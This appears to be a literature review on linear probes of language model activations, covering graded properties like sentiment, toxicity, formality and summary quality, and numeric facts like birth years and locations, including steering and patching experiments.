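A bootstrap interval estimates how much a score depends on which items are in the test set. The researcher draws items from the test set with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, recomputes the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting scores form the interval.

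If several items come from one source, she should resample whole sources, including all of a source's items each time it is drawn. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of predictions across language models, had 27,516 text segments from 3,270 prompts and resampled the prompts. Segments of the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 27,516 separate observations would. If all segments of a prompt were effectively copies, resampling them individually would make the interval too narrow by a factor of about √(27,516/3,270), or 2.9. Resampling whole sources is also unreliable when there are very few, as with the nine learner corpora, and it is better to report each source's result.

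Comparisons between two probes should score both on the same resamples of the test data. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) scored every set of ordinal probes on the same 10,000 resamples of 320 test summaries and computed the differences. This is more sensitive than checking whether two separate intervals overlap, because a resample full of difficult summaries lowers both scores and so changes their difference less. The study kept the fitted probes fixed, so its intervals do not include the variation from training on different summaries. Including that variation would also require resampling the training sources and refitting the probes each time.

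## Results for sentiment, toxicity, formality and quality ratings

People routinely rate texts for sentiment, toxicity, formality and quality, so all four are natural targets for an intensity probe. But most published probes for these properties are trained on yes/no labels. Some researchers then test the resulting direction on graded ratings, but fewer train a probe on graded ratings directly.

The two designs support different conclusions. A probe fitted to graded ratings learns from its labels where each level should lie, and it may build the scale out of separate features, as in Gurnee and Tegmark's example of a latitude probe that can use only country features. A direction fitted to a contrast, such as very positive against very negative sentences, has no labels for the middle of the scale. If it still orders mild sentences correctly, the order was already present in the activations.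 But the direction may miss some of what distinguishes neighbouring levels, so a low correlation is only weak evidence against a scale.

### Sentiment

In 2023 the main question was whether language models had a single direction for sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) put 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives into templates such as "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE" and recorded the activation at the adjective. They then computed a sentiment direction with each of five methods, including logistic regression and the difference between the two groups' average activations. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, any two of these directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 between any of them and a random direction.

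They then projected words from web text onto one of the directions, divided the range of scores into 20 equal bins, and had GPT-4 label 20 words from each bin as positive, neutral or negative. Negative words dominated one end and positive words the other, with a wide neutral zone between them instead of a smooth gradation. Tigges and colleagues attribute this zone to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap with the direction. With only three labels, this test could not show whether "superb" scores above "decent", since both count as positive. Their test on film-review phrases had the same limitation because they reduced the dataset's labels to positive and negative.

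Their interventions show that the models use this direction. Removing it eliminated 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film-review sentences, and removing it only at commas accounted for nearly half of that loss. In another experiment, they started from a favourable review, and the continuations became more negative as they added larger negative multiples of the direction. This suggests that the direction controls the degree of sentiment as well as its sign, but the researchers did not compare the size of each step with human ratings.

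Gagne and Dayan trained quantile probes on continuous targets. They used the final-layer activations of GPT-2 large for two million sentences, mostly from Reddit, and tested the probes on a million others. The target for valence, meaning how positive or negative a sentence is, was a sentiment classifier's probability of "positive" minus its probability of "negative", which gives a scale from −1 to 1. For determination, admiration, annoyance and anxiety, the target was another classifier's estimate of the chance that a human rater would apply that label.

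Gagne and Dayan measured calibration rather than correlation. If a 90% quantile is well calibrated, 90% of the actual scores fall below it. The largest error was under one percentage point for valence and between two and seven points for the four emotions. On its own, this is weak evidence that the probes can tell sentences apart, because a probe that always predicted the quantiles of the whole dataset, whatever the text, would also be well calibrated. In a more informative test, Gagne and Dayan compared the predicted quantiles with the actual distribution of final scores for each of the 1,000 most common sentence openings. The largest gap for each opening, averaged across openings, was 0.1 on scales one or two units long.

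A bigger problem is that both classifiers used to produce the targets were built to estimate the probability that a text contains a sentiment. Gagne and Dayan acknowledge this and say that the classifiers "do not directly capture the intensity of emotional expression". Clear but mild praise would get a valence near 1. The experiment therefore shows that a probe can predict a classifier's confidence from GPT-2's activations, often several words before the sentence ends.

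*Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2025) uses human ratings of 6,300 sentences from Danish hymns, Hans Christian Andersen's fairy tales, Hemingway's prose and Sylvia Plath's poetry. At least two people rated each sentence from 1 to 9. Lyngbaek and colleagues took the 204 sentences with an average rating of 7 or more and the 168 with an average of 3 or less, and computed each group's average activation in a small multilingual sentence-embedding model. They used the difference between the two averages as the sentiment direction and tested it on the remaining sentences, including every sentence in the middle of the scale.

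The table gives Spearman correlations with the average human rating. The classifier is the strongest general-purpose multilingual one tested. Its intensity score is its confidence, with a minus sign if the output is "negative", or zero if the output is "neutral".

| Genre | Between human raters | Contrast direction | Sentiment classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hymns | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Fairy tales | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
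| Prose | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Poetry | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

The direction does about as well within each genre, so differences between genres alone don't explain the correlation of 0.66. The direction must also order sentences rated between 3 and 7, although it had no training examples in that range. Judging by the training counts, about nine in ten test sentences fall there. Sorting the test sentences perfectly into negative, neutral and positive at those cut-offs, without ordering them within each group, would give a Spearman correlation of only about 0.5, or somewhat more if many sentences share exactly the same rating.

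It is less clear how finely the new scores order the sentences. The classifier's scores form three clumps, at zero and near the two ends, but still correlate with the ratings at 0.60. Much of the correlation could therefore come from separating slightly positive sentences from slightly negative ones. Lyngbaek and colleagues value the new scores mainly because they fill the gaps between the clumps. This matters when literary scholars smooth scores over a whole novel to trace how its emotional tone changes.

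They also write that their method meets or exceeds the agreement between raters in every genre, but their own figures for hymns and fairy tales are slightly below it. The noise ceiling is also higher than the agreement between two raters. When two raters correlate at 0.63, the ceiling for predicting their average rating is about 0.88, and the direction reaches three-quarters of that.

Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found a valence direction without positive or negative labels. Radwan wrote roughly 50 short passages for each of nine categories, including anger, joy, tenderness and a neutral baseline, and averaged the final-token activations within each category. The direction is the first principal component of the nine averages. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it separated favourable from unfavourable film-review sentences with an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.828 for a probe trained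 on 6,920 labelled sentences. In practice, some labels are still needed to choose the layer and the sign of the component, which is arbitrary. With Qwen3-8B, the direction was no better than chance in the middle layer and reached 0.787 only after a search over five layers.

The text labels in this test were yes/no, so the only graded evidence comes from images. Radwan built a similar direction in an image model and compared its scores with human valence ratings of 11,811 pictures. The Pearson correlation was 0.636, compared with 0.81 for a supervised probe and at most 0.112 for random directions.

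Radwan also reports that a classifier trained on scores for text works on images, sounds and brain recordings. This is weaker evidence of a shared scale than it seems, because the classifier only multiplies the score by a slope and adds a constant. If the slope is positive, the order of the scores doesn't change, and AUROC depends only on that order. The AUROC on images is therefore 0.961 whether the classifier was trained on text, sounds or brain recordings.

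| Study | What the direction or probe was fitted to | Test targets | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | 60 positive and negative adjectives | GPT-4's labels for words with extreme scores | 78–89% correct |
| Gagne and Dayan | Continuous classifier scores | The same scores for new sentences | Valence quantiles within 1 point |
| Lyngbaek and colleagues | 372 very positive or negative sentences | Human ratings from 1 to 9 | Spearman 0.66 |
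| Radwan, text | Averages for nine emotions | Yes/no labels | AUROC 0.772 |
| Radwan, images | Averages for nine emotions | Human valence ratings | Pearson 0.636 |

None of these studies fits a linear probe to graded human ratings of text, even though sentiment is the most studied of the four properties.

### Toxicity

A toxicity score of 0.6 can be a classifier's estimate of the probability that a comment is toxic, the share of raters who called it toxic, or a measure of how severe it is. These can differ widely. Suppose ten people read a comment that calls another user a clown. All ten might find it mildly toxic, so the share is 1.0 but the severity is low. If only four of them recognise a coded threat in a second comment, its share is 0.4, although those four may consider it very serious. A probe trained on the share of raters would learn to score the first comment higher, while one trained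 on severity might learn to score the second higher.

The available studies mostly turn the score into a yes/no label instead of predicting it. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had the small language model Gemma-3-1B respond to toxic online comments and averaged its activations over each response. A separate classifier gave each response a toxicity score from 0 to 1. They labelled responses scoring at least 0.5 as toxic and trained logistic probes on 500 examples each. With this cutoff, a response scoring 0.51 gets the same label as one scoring 0.99 but a different label from one scoring 0.49.

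They nevertheless used the probe's output as a graded score. For each of 10,000 comments, they generated five responses and used the one with the lowest probe probability as the preferred example and the one with the highest as the rejected example. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes preferred responses more likely. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. When they used the original classifier to choose the pairs, it fell to 11%. The difference is three responses out of 100 in a single training run, so it could easily be chance. The result shows that the probe ranked responses well enough to pick useful extremes, but it does not test the order of the three responses in between.

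Two other studies follow the same pattern. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) reports linear probes that separated toxic from non-toxic inputs with over 91% accuracy in four models. Subtracting larger multiples of the probe's direction from the activations made the output less toxic, but also less fluent by the usual measure. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) finds toxic words in a model's output by removing each word in turn and measuring how far a classifier's toxicity score falls. The size of the fall shows how much the word contributes to the score, but the method uses it only to decide whether to label the word toxic.

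No one appears to have published results for a linear probe fitted to continuous toxicity scores. This is hard to confirm, since such a probe could be a minor experiment in a paper on another subject. Gagne and Dayan suggest toxicity as a target for future quantile probes, and Radwan lists it among the graded attributes not yet tested with the nine-category method.

### Formality

Formality comes in degrees. Lahiri and Lu (2011), in *Inter-rater Agreement on Sentence Formality*, give the sequence "Howdy!!", "How r u?" and "How are you?", in which each greeting is more formal than the one before. They asked two students to rate 500 sentences from 1 (very informal) to 5 (very formal), without telling them what counted as formal. The sentences came in equal numbers from online forums, blogs, news and academic papers.

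The table gives the agreement between the two raters. The last column is the estimated noise ceiling for a probe that predicts the average of their ratings.

| Source | Spearman correlation | Krippendorff's alpha | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forums | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Blogs | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| News | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Papers | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.87 |

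The two raters agreed more over all sentences than within any one source, because both found papers more formal than forum posts. A probe that only recognised the source of a sentence would therefore also correlate with their ratings over all sentences. Within academic papers, the raters hardly agreed, and even a perfect probe would be expected to have a correlation of only about 0.53 with their average rating. Ratings from two people are a poor basis for testing fine distinctions of formality, at least without clearer instructions.

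Lahiri and Lu present the agreement more favourably, partly because the cosine similarity between the two lists of ratings was 0.96. This measure is misleading for ratings that are all positive, because two unrelated lists with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 would have a cosine similarity of 0.9. For academic papers, the cosine similarity was 0.97 even though the rank correlation was 0.16. Chance-corrected agreement on news sentences did improve with the graded scale, to 0.16 from 0.02 in an earlier experiment with formal/informal labels.

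As with toxicity, there seem to be no published probes fitted to continuous formality ratings. The closest work is on slang. In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) collected 8,621 English, Hebrew and Russian sentences containing words with both a literal and a slang meaning, such as "fire". Because the same word appears in both kinds of sentence, vocabulary alone cannot distinguish slang from literal use. Researchers can also check for this problem with a baseline of static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector.

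Kialy and colleagues examined Gemma-2-9B-IT with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents an activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked the features by how much more often each was active for slang than for literal uses. At one layer, ten features were in the top 100 for all three languages, compared with an average of 0.74 when the labels were shuffled. Amplifying the shared features changed the formality of the model's output in these languages and in six others. However, they chose the features using yes/no labels, and slang is only one part of formality.

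### Summary quality

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* compares probes fitted to human quality ratings with the scores that language models give when asked to judge a text. The judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 with 27 billion parameters each, rated the 1,600 news summaries in the SummEval benchmark, which 16 summarisation systems had produced from 100 articles. Three experts had rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, and the median of their ratings was the target.

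The researchers gave each judge the definition of a criterion, a description of the five levels and the summary. For the stated score, they calculated the expected value from the judge's probabilities for the digits 1 to 5 and rounded it. They also recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt at layer 53, near the end of both models. They fitted ordinal probes with the all-threshold loss on 1,280 summaries and tested them on the other 320. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha with the experts.

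| Criterion | Gemma 3, stated score | Gemma 3, probe | Qwen 3.5, stated score | Qwen 3.5, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.679 | 0.590 | 0.679 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.555 | 0.532 | 0.615 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.581 | −0.106 | 0.587 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.578 |

The probe, which was trained on expert ratings, agrees better with the experts in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception is Gemma 3 on consistency.

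The change in alpha for fluency looks large, but a judge can have a negative alpha even when it ranks the summaries in the right order. Suppose the experts give eight of ten summaries a 5 and the other two a 4, while the judge gives the same eight a 3 and the same two a 2. The orders agree perfectly, yet the ordinal alpha is −0.64 because every score is two levels too low. The judges here may also have scored too low, because their instructions penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. Crowd workers who rated the same summaries also had a negative alpha with the experts, −0.39. A rank correlation would show how much of the gain comes from better ordering and how much from correcting the overall level of the scores.

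The main advantage of training a probe on expert labels is that, besides finding a direction, it learns how generous the experts are and how often they use each level. The judge has to infer both from a short description. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers also fitted a probe to the judge's stated score, so that the score could be shifted and stretched to match the experts' ratings. This improved agreement with the experts, but probes on the activations still agreed with them more. The activations therefore seem to contain some information about quality that the stated score lacks, though the gap is smaller than the table suggests.

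The split between training and test data is another concern. The researchers balanced it by rating but did not keep summaries of the same article, or from the same system, on the same side of the split. About 80 of each system's 100 summaries were in the training set. A probe could therefore learn to recognise a system's style and predict that system's average rating.

The researchers reply that the article explains almost none of the variance in the ratings and the system explains at most 31%. But a probe that recognised every system perfectly could still reach a correlation of √0.31, or 0.56, on the criterion where systems differ most, which is not far below the agreement in the table. The researchers also argue that such a probe would predict all four criteria about equally well, whereas features chosen for one criterion predicted it better than features pooled from all four. This is some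 evidence, but a system can be fluent and still unreliable, so a probe that recognised systems could learn each system's average rating on each criterion separately. Stronger evidence is that simple text statistics, which might reveal a system's style, reached an alpha of at most 0.138. Testing on systems absent from training would show whether the probe relies on recognising systems, but the researchers rejected such splits because some rating levels would have too few examples.

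The study also used sparse autoencoders to see how many features the probes needed. The researchers kept features that were active disproportionately often for summaries rated 4 or 5, or for summaries rated 1 to 3. Between 42 and 87 features per criterion were enough to match or nearly match the probe on the full activation, which had more than 5,000 numbers. In seven of the eight cases, more of these features marked poor summaries than good ones. A quality score could therefore be largely a count of flaws, which would still be a usable scale. But the selection favours features that separate two groups, and overall agreement does not show whether the probes can distinguish a 4 from a 5.

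### Stated ratings in other tasks

The same gap between probes and stated ratings appears with images. In *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models that accept images and text four tasks with ordered answers: a person's age group, the severity of diabetic eye disease, the decade of a photograph and its aesthetic quality. They trained softmax probes at every layer. The Spearman correlation between predicted and true levels was at least 0.756 for every model and task, and reached 0.938 for age. These figures are somewhat optimistic because each comes from the layer that did best on the test data.

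When asked to answer with a digit, the models were 16 to 77 percentage points less accurate than the probes. As with the summaries, the probes' training must account for some of this gap, because a probe learns how common each level is and where the graders drew the boundaries. But that training does not explain why some models answered much more accurately than others. For eye disease, the probes on three models had correlations between 0.756 and 0.758, while the models' own answers to a simple prompt were right 69% of the time for Qwen3-VL, 15% for LLaVA-NeXT and 14% for Gemma-4. Models with equally informative activations can evidently differ widely in how well they use that information to answer.

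Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation by a vector for that token. They found that only about 1% of the squared length of the probe's direction lay in the space spanned by the vectors for the five digits. This overlap is small but larger than chance, since five vectors span only five dimensions, and in a model with 4,096 dimensions a random direction would have about 0.1% of its squared length there. Also, the direction a probe reads from doesn't have to match the direction that encodes the concept.

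Hazenoot and colleagues studied environmental, social and governance (ESG) content in financial texts. They asked four models whether a sentence concerned a topic and used the relative probability of "yes" as the stated score. Probes trained on 1,000 labelled sentences had a higher AUROC than the stated scores in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by 0.046 on average. A better cut-off cannot explain this difference, because AUROC depends only on how the sentences are ranked. With 100 training labels, the probes were at least as accurate as the models' own answers in 8 of the 12 combinations, and with 250 labels in 11.

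However, that study used yes/no labels, so the better ordering concerns which sentences are on the topic. The test with artificial paragraphs measured only how much of a text is about the topic, though this may be what an analyst wants to know about a company's report.

### Essay scores on new questions

*Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a quality scale for student essays carries over to new questions. It trained ridge probes on essays answering seven of eight questions and tested them on essays answering the eighth, repeating this for each question. The probes used the output of individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer, instead of the residual stream. For Qwen3-8B, the average QWK was 0.654, with a range of 0.521 to 0.718 across questions. The best earlier system designed for this task averaged 0.597.

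Chi and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair because they reported whichever head did best on the test essays. Llama-2-7B, which averaged 0.652, has 1,024 heads. Choosing the best layer in this way inflated QWK only slightly in Bernardelle and colleagues' search-relevance experiments, but chance can inflate the best score more when there are so many heads to choose from. The test is also easier than the one in the proficiency study, where the held-out corpora differed in language and in how raters assigned levels.

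Chi and colleagues take the success of linear probes as evidence that the models encode essay quality largely linearly. Their nonlinear probes did worse on the same heads, with an average QWK of 0.554 for Qwen3-8B. But nonlinear probes can represent any linear read-out, so they probably scored lower because they overfitted the training questions. The result shows that linear probes transfer better between questions, but it doesn't rule out that the models also encode quality nonlinearly.

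They also tested whether the probes measured separate qualities, such as organisation, word choice and grammar. For each trait, they computed a direction from the differences between the average activations at every pair of score levels. For five of the eight questions, the directions for different traits were close together, with average cosine similarities often above 0.8. Human graders tend to score the traits of an essay up or down together, so a probe trained on their scores for organisation may mostly measure overall quality.

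### The wording around the text

In several of these experiments, the probe's accuracy depended on the prompt given to the model. When Chi and colleagues removed the instruction to evaluate the essay from a given perspective, the average QWK for Llama-2-7B fell from 0.652 to 0.541. Removing the essay question as well lowered it to 0.527. The effect was larger for the eye-disease images of Li and colleagues, where the correlation was about 0.757 when the prompt described the levels and the form of the answer, but between 0.255 and 0.365 with a neutral prompt. For ESG content, Hazenoot and colleagues found that accuracy varied by three to five percentage points across seven wordings of the prompt when the probe used the last token.

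This is probably because the last token's activation mostly reflects information used for the next output, and a request for a rating makes the rating relevant at that position. A low correlation under a neutral prompt may therefore mean only that the next output did not require the model to gather that information there. A high correlation under a detailed prompt may partly measure a judgement that the model makes on request. Researchers need the neutral prompt to test whether a model represents intensity during ordinary reading. If they want the best measurements instead, they need a prompt that asks for the rating in the same words for every text.

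## Results for numeric attributes

Birth years, latitudes and populations have correct values, so disagreement between raters does not limit probes for them as it does probes for sentiment or quality. The distances between the values are also meaningful, so researchers can test for spacing as well as separation and order.

### Places and dates

Much of this work builds on Gurnee and Tegmark, who assembled six datasets of names: three of places with their coordinates, and three of people, works or headlines with their dates. They ran each name through a frozen model, recorded the activation at its last token and fitted a ridge probe at every layer. They kept related names, such as all the songs by one artist, on the same side of the train-test split.

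The table gives R² on test names for the smallest and largest Llama-2 models, using a layer 60% of the way through each. The nonlinear probe has one hidden layer of 256 units.

| Target | Names | Linear, 7B | Linear, 70B | Nonlinear, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| Coordinates, United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| Coordinates, New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
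| Death year of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Publication date of headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

An R² of 0.835 for death years means the typical error is about 41% of the standard deviation of the years. For places in New York City, the corresponding figure is 80%. Gurnee and Tegmark expected this weak result because most of those places are obscure. R² generally rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

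The nonlinear probe beat the linear one in only 9 of 18 comparisons across three model sizes, and never by more than 0.020. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly. The evidence is weaker for headlines in the 7B model. The nonlinear probe scored 0.097 lower than the linear one there, so it may have overfit and missed a real nonlinear pattern, as with the essay probes.

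Asking for the fact before giving the name made little or no difference, although putting ten random tokens before the name lowered R². The probes for essay quality and eye disease depended much more on the prompt, probably because a model retrieves facts about a well-known place as it processes the name, but only evaluates an essay when prompted to.

Gurnee and Tegmark also tested whether a probe might build its map from country labels. They left one country or century at a time out of the training data and measured the share of other names whose predictions fell closer to the true value than the correct name's prediction did. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, leaving out a name's century raised this error only from 0.115 to 0.119, but leaving out its country raised it from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes placed missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to other places,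 but not at the right coordinates. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, later found that model activations outperform fixed word vectors mostly in identifying the right country or century.

### Predicting the model's own answers

Heinzerling and Inui asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and trained a probe to predict the model's answer instead of the true value. If the model gives 1912 for someone born in 1902, the target is 1912. The model's factual errors therefore don't count as probe errors, but a high R² doesn't show that the model's answers are correct.

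The experiments used six Wikidata properties, with 1,000 well-known entities for each. PLS probes with increasing numbers of components were fitted to the activation at the end of each entity's name, about 30% of the way through the layers. The last column covers Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B.

| Property | R², Llama 2 13B | Components at the highest R² | Components for 95% of it | R², three other models |
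|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | 0.91 | 7 | 4 | 0.75–0.90 |
| Death year | 0.84 | 12 | 4 | 0.61–0.82 |
| Latitude | 0.82 | 10 | 5 | 0.67–0.83 |
| Longitude | 0.79 | 17 | 6 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Population | 0.79 | 5 | 4 | 0.67–0.76 |
| Elevation | 0.43 | 3 | 2 | 0.23–0.41 |

Controls with shuffled answers or random activations found no predictive components.

Later PLS components can cancel irrelevant variation that the first one picked up, so needing seven components to predict a birth year doesn't show that the model represents birth years in seven dimensions.

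### Monotonic representation and the patching test

Heinzerling and Inui call a property's representation linear if the differences between entities' activations all lie along one vector u. It is also monotonic if entities with larger values lie further along u. For three entities with values q_h > q_i > q_j and activations x_h, x_i and x_j, this means

x_h − x_j = α_hj u and x_i − x_j = α_ij u, with α_hj > α_ij

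The definition covers order but not spacing. If people born in 1902, 1929 and 1957 had positions 0, 1 and 10 along u, the representation would be monotonic even though the years are almost evenly spaced.

Real activations can't satisfy the definition literally, because two people differ in many ways besides their birth years. Heinzerling and Inui therefore tested whether moving an activation steadily along u moves the model's answer steadily in one direction, as the definition implies.

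For each leading PLS component, the researchers added α times its direction to the activations of 100 new entities. They raised α in 80 steps, over a range matched to the extent of the training activations along that direction. A model can partly undo an edit made in only one place, so they edited five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the entity's name. They measured the Spearman correlation between α and the model's answers.

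The table shows some of the answers for Karl Popper, who was born in 1902. α is scaled so that the largest edit is 1.

| α | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 5 | Component 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 | 1929 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1930 | 1957 | 1902 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 | 1901 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 | 1906 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

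The other two components had correlations of 0.72 and 0.97. The first PLS component was not the best one for changing the answers.

A component can also have very uneven effects despite a high rank correlation. Component 2 has a correlation of 0.87 but can only make the year later, never earlier. Component 5 reaches 0.98, yet the 21 settings that Heinzerling and Inui list for it produce only eight different years, with a jump from 1968 to 2012. The effects on population were even more uneven. One small step changed the answer for the town of Zittau from 40,000 to 10 million. Larger edits gave 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, which are probably common in the training text as the populations of China and the world.

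### What the interventions add to decoding

Unlike decoding, patching tests whether changing the activation changes the model's answer. The two tests can rank properties differently. Elevation was by far the hardest property to decode in Llama 2 13B but among the easiest to change, with an average rank correlation of 0.88 between α and the answer. Longitude had an R² of 0.79 but a correlation of only 0.55. The break at 180 degrees, where the numbers jump from one end of the scale to the other, may explain part of that gap. Birth year did well on both tests, with a correlation of 0.84.

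The edits also changed answers to other questions. Moving activations along the birth-year direction shifted the answers about death years, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this is reasonable, since someone born a century later should also die later, but the effects were widespread. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. In the 13B model, the averages were 0.85 and 0.58. The 0.85 is hard to reconcile with the low figures for longitude and for population, at 0.65, so Heinzerling and Inui may have calculated it differently. They suggest that the smaller model may use a shared direction for "small" and "large" and turn it into a year or a population depending on the question.

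The prompts may contribute to the overlap. In the prompt "In what year was Karl Popper born?", the word "born" comes after the name, so at the position where the activation was measured, the model has not yet read which date the question is about.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, used Heinzerling and Inui's birth-year data to test whether the probe that predicts best also steers best. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit would reveal the decade. At layer 8, they compared three directions:

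- the weights from ordinary least squares
- the weights from ridge regression
- a direction from distributed alignment search (DAS), which ignores prediction accuracy and looks for the direction along which edits best control the output

Each test of a direction used two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one born in the 1980s. The test moved the first person's activation along the direction to the second person's position and left everything else unchanged. If the model used the direction for birth years, its answer for the first person should move towards the 1980s. The table gives the squared error, in decades, between the model's answer and the second person's decade.

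| Direction | R² on the data used for fitting | Error after the edit | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.93 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge regression | 0.75 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.31 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe had the highest R², but editing along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as making no edit. The DAS direction was the worst for prediction but the best for steering.

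The least-squares probe puts much of its weight on directions in which activations hardly vary. Swapping two people's positions along the probe's direction therefore changes the activation very little. A larger change might have some effect, but it would take the activation outside its usual range.

On new names, the least-squares probe's R² fell to 0.62, below the ridge probe's 0.72, so an ordinary held-out test would have exposed the problem in this case. Such a test can miss the problem in other cases. In a small artificial network, the least-squares probe had about a tenth of the ridge probe's error on held-out data, but editing along the least-squares probe's direction still had almost no effect. More data may not fix the problem, which remained when Emneby and colleagues fitted the probe to every possible input sequence of up to eight symbols.

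These results are evidence against steering molecules with unpenalised weights, as Elabid and colleagues did. But Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty that gave the best steering on the same data, and even DAS removed only about half of the error. The language model result also comes from only one model and one property.

### Telling one attribute from another

People born later also tend to start work later, so a probe for one date may partly measure the other. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with PLS probes on two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models. The test data had three dates for each of 402 people, and area, elevation, population, latitude and longitude for each of 777 places. In a larger sample, the rank correlation was 0.98 between birth year and the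 start of a person's working life, and 0.57 between area and population.

Each probe was applied to prompts about the other attributes. The probe trained on the start of work predicted birth years better than the probe trained on birth years. Some correlations across attributes were stronger than the real relationship between the attributes could explain.

Partial correlation helps to separate two related attributes. It measures how closely the predictions ŷ follow an attribute y beyond what a second attribute z can explain:

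r(ŷ, y | z) = (r(ŷ, y) − r(ŷ, z) · r(y, z)) / √((1 − r(ŷ, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²))

Suppose the predictions of a birth-year probe correlate at 0.92 with birth year and at 0.90 with the start of work, and the two dates correlate at 0.98. The probe seems to follow both dates about equally well. The partial correlation with birth year, controlling for the start of work, is

(0.92 − 0.90 × 0.98) / √((1 − 0.90²)(1 − 0.98²)) = 0.038 / 0.087 = 0.44

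The probe's partial correlation with the start of work, controlling for birth year, is −0.02. The probe therefore tracks birth year, and it correlates with the start of work about as much as the correlation between the two dates would predict.

Takagi and colleagues use rank correlations in this formula to compute two quantities. Fidelity is the partial correlation between the probe's predictions and the attribute it was trained on, controlling for the other attribute. Contamination is how well the probe predicts the other attribute on prompts about that attribute, controlling for the one it was trained on. The table gives approximate results for Llama 3.1 8B.

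| Probe trained on | Other attribute | Fidelity | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year | Start of work | Peak above 0.3 | Below 0.2 |
| Start of work | Birth year | Below 0.2 | Above 0.4 |
| Population | Area | Above 0.7 | Below 0.3 |
| Area | Population | Below 0.6 | Above 0.4 |

The probes for birth year and population mostly measure the intended attribute, but the probe for the start of work also picks up birth year, and the probe for area also picks up population. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store common facts more strongly and that less common facts become mixed with them. For example, a model that hasn't learned when someone's career began could still estimate the date from their birth year.

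Contamination may also be high because the prompts ask about the other attribute and the direction carries whatever quantity the question is about. This would fit Heinzerling and Inui's idea of a shared direction for small and large values. Partial correlation can't distinguish between these explanations, and this version controls for only one other attribute at a time.

### Irrelevant numbers in the prompt

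Unrelated numbers in the prompt can also shift a probe's score. Takagi and colleagues placed questions and answers about other entities before the real question. One prompt listed the areas of four other towns, all between 120 and 135, before the question about Sapporo's area. They measured the partial correlation between the model's answer and the average of the example answers, controlling for the true answer. This correlation rose with the number of examples in all four models and was higher in the smaller models.

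With eight examples, the probe's predictions at the final question mark also followed the average of the examples. In the Llama models, this effect peaked around the middle layers. The predictions were less closely related to the model's final answer, especially in the larger models. Larger models may therefore encode the irrelevant numbers in their activations but use them less when answering.

Some of this drift may be sensible, since a model that doesn't know a town's area can reasonably guess something close to the areas of other towns. But it is a problem for anyone who uses a probe to measure a quantity in long documents, because the score may partly reflect other numbers in the text.

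### The size of a written number

The probes described so far predict facts that the model has to recall. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested whether activations also reflect the size of a number that appears in the text. They asked seven models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They then trained ridge probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number from the activation at its last token.

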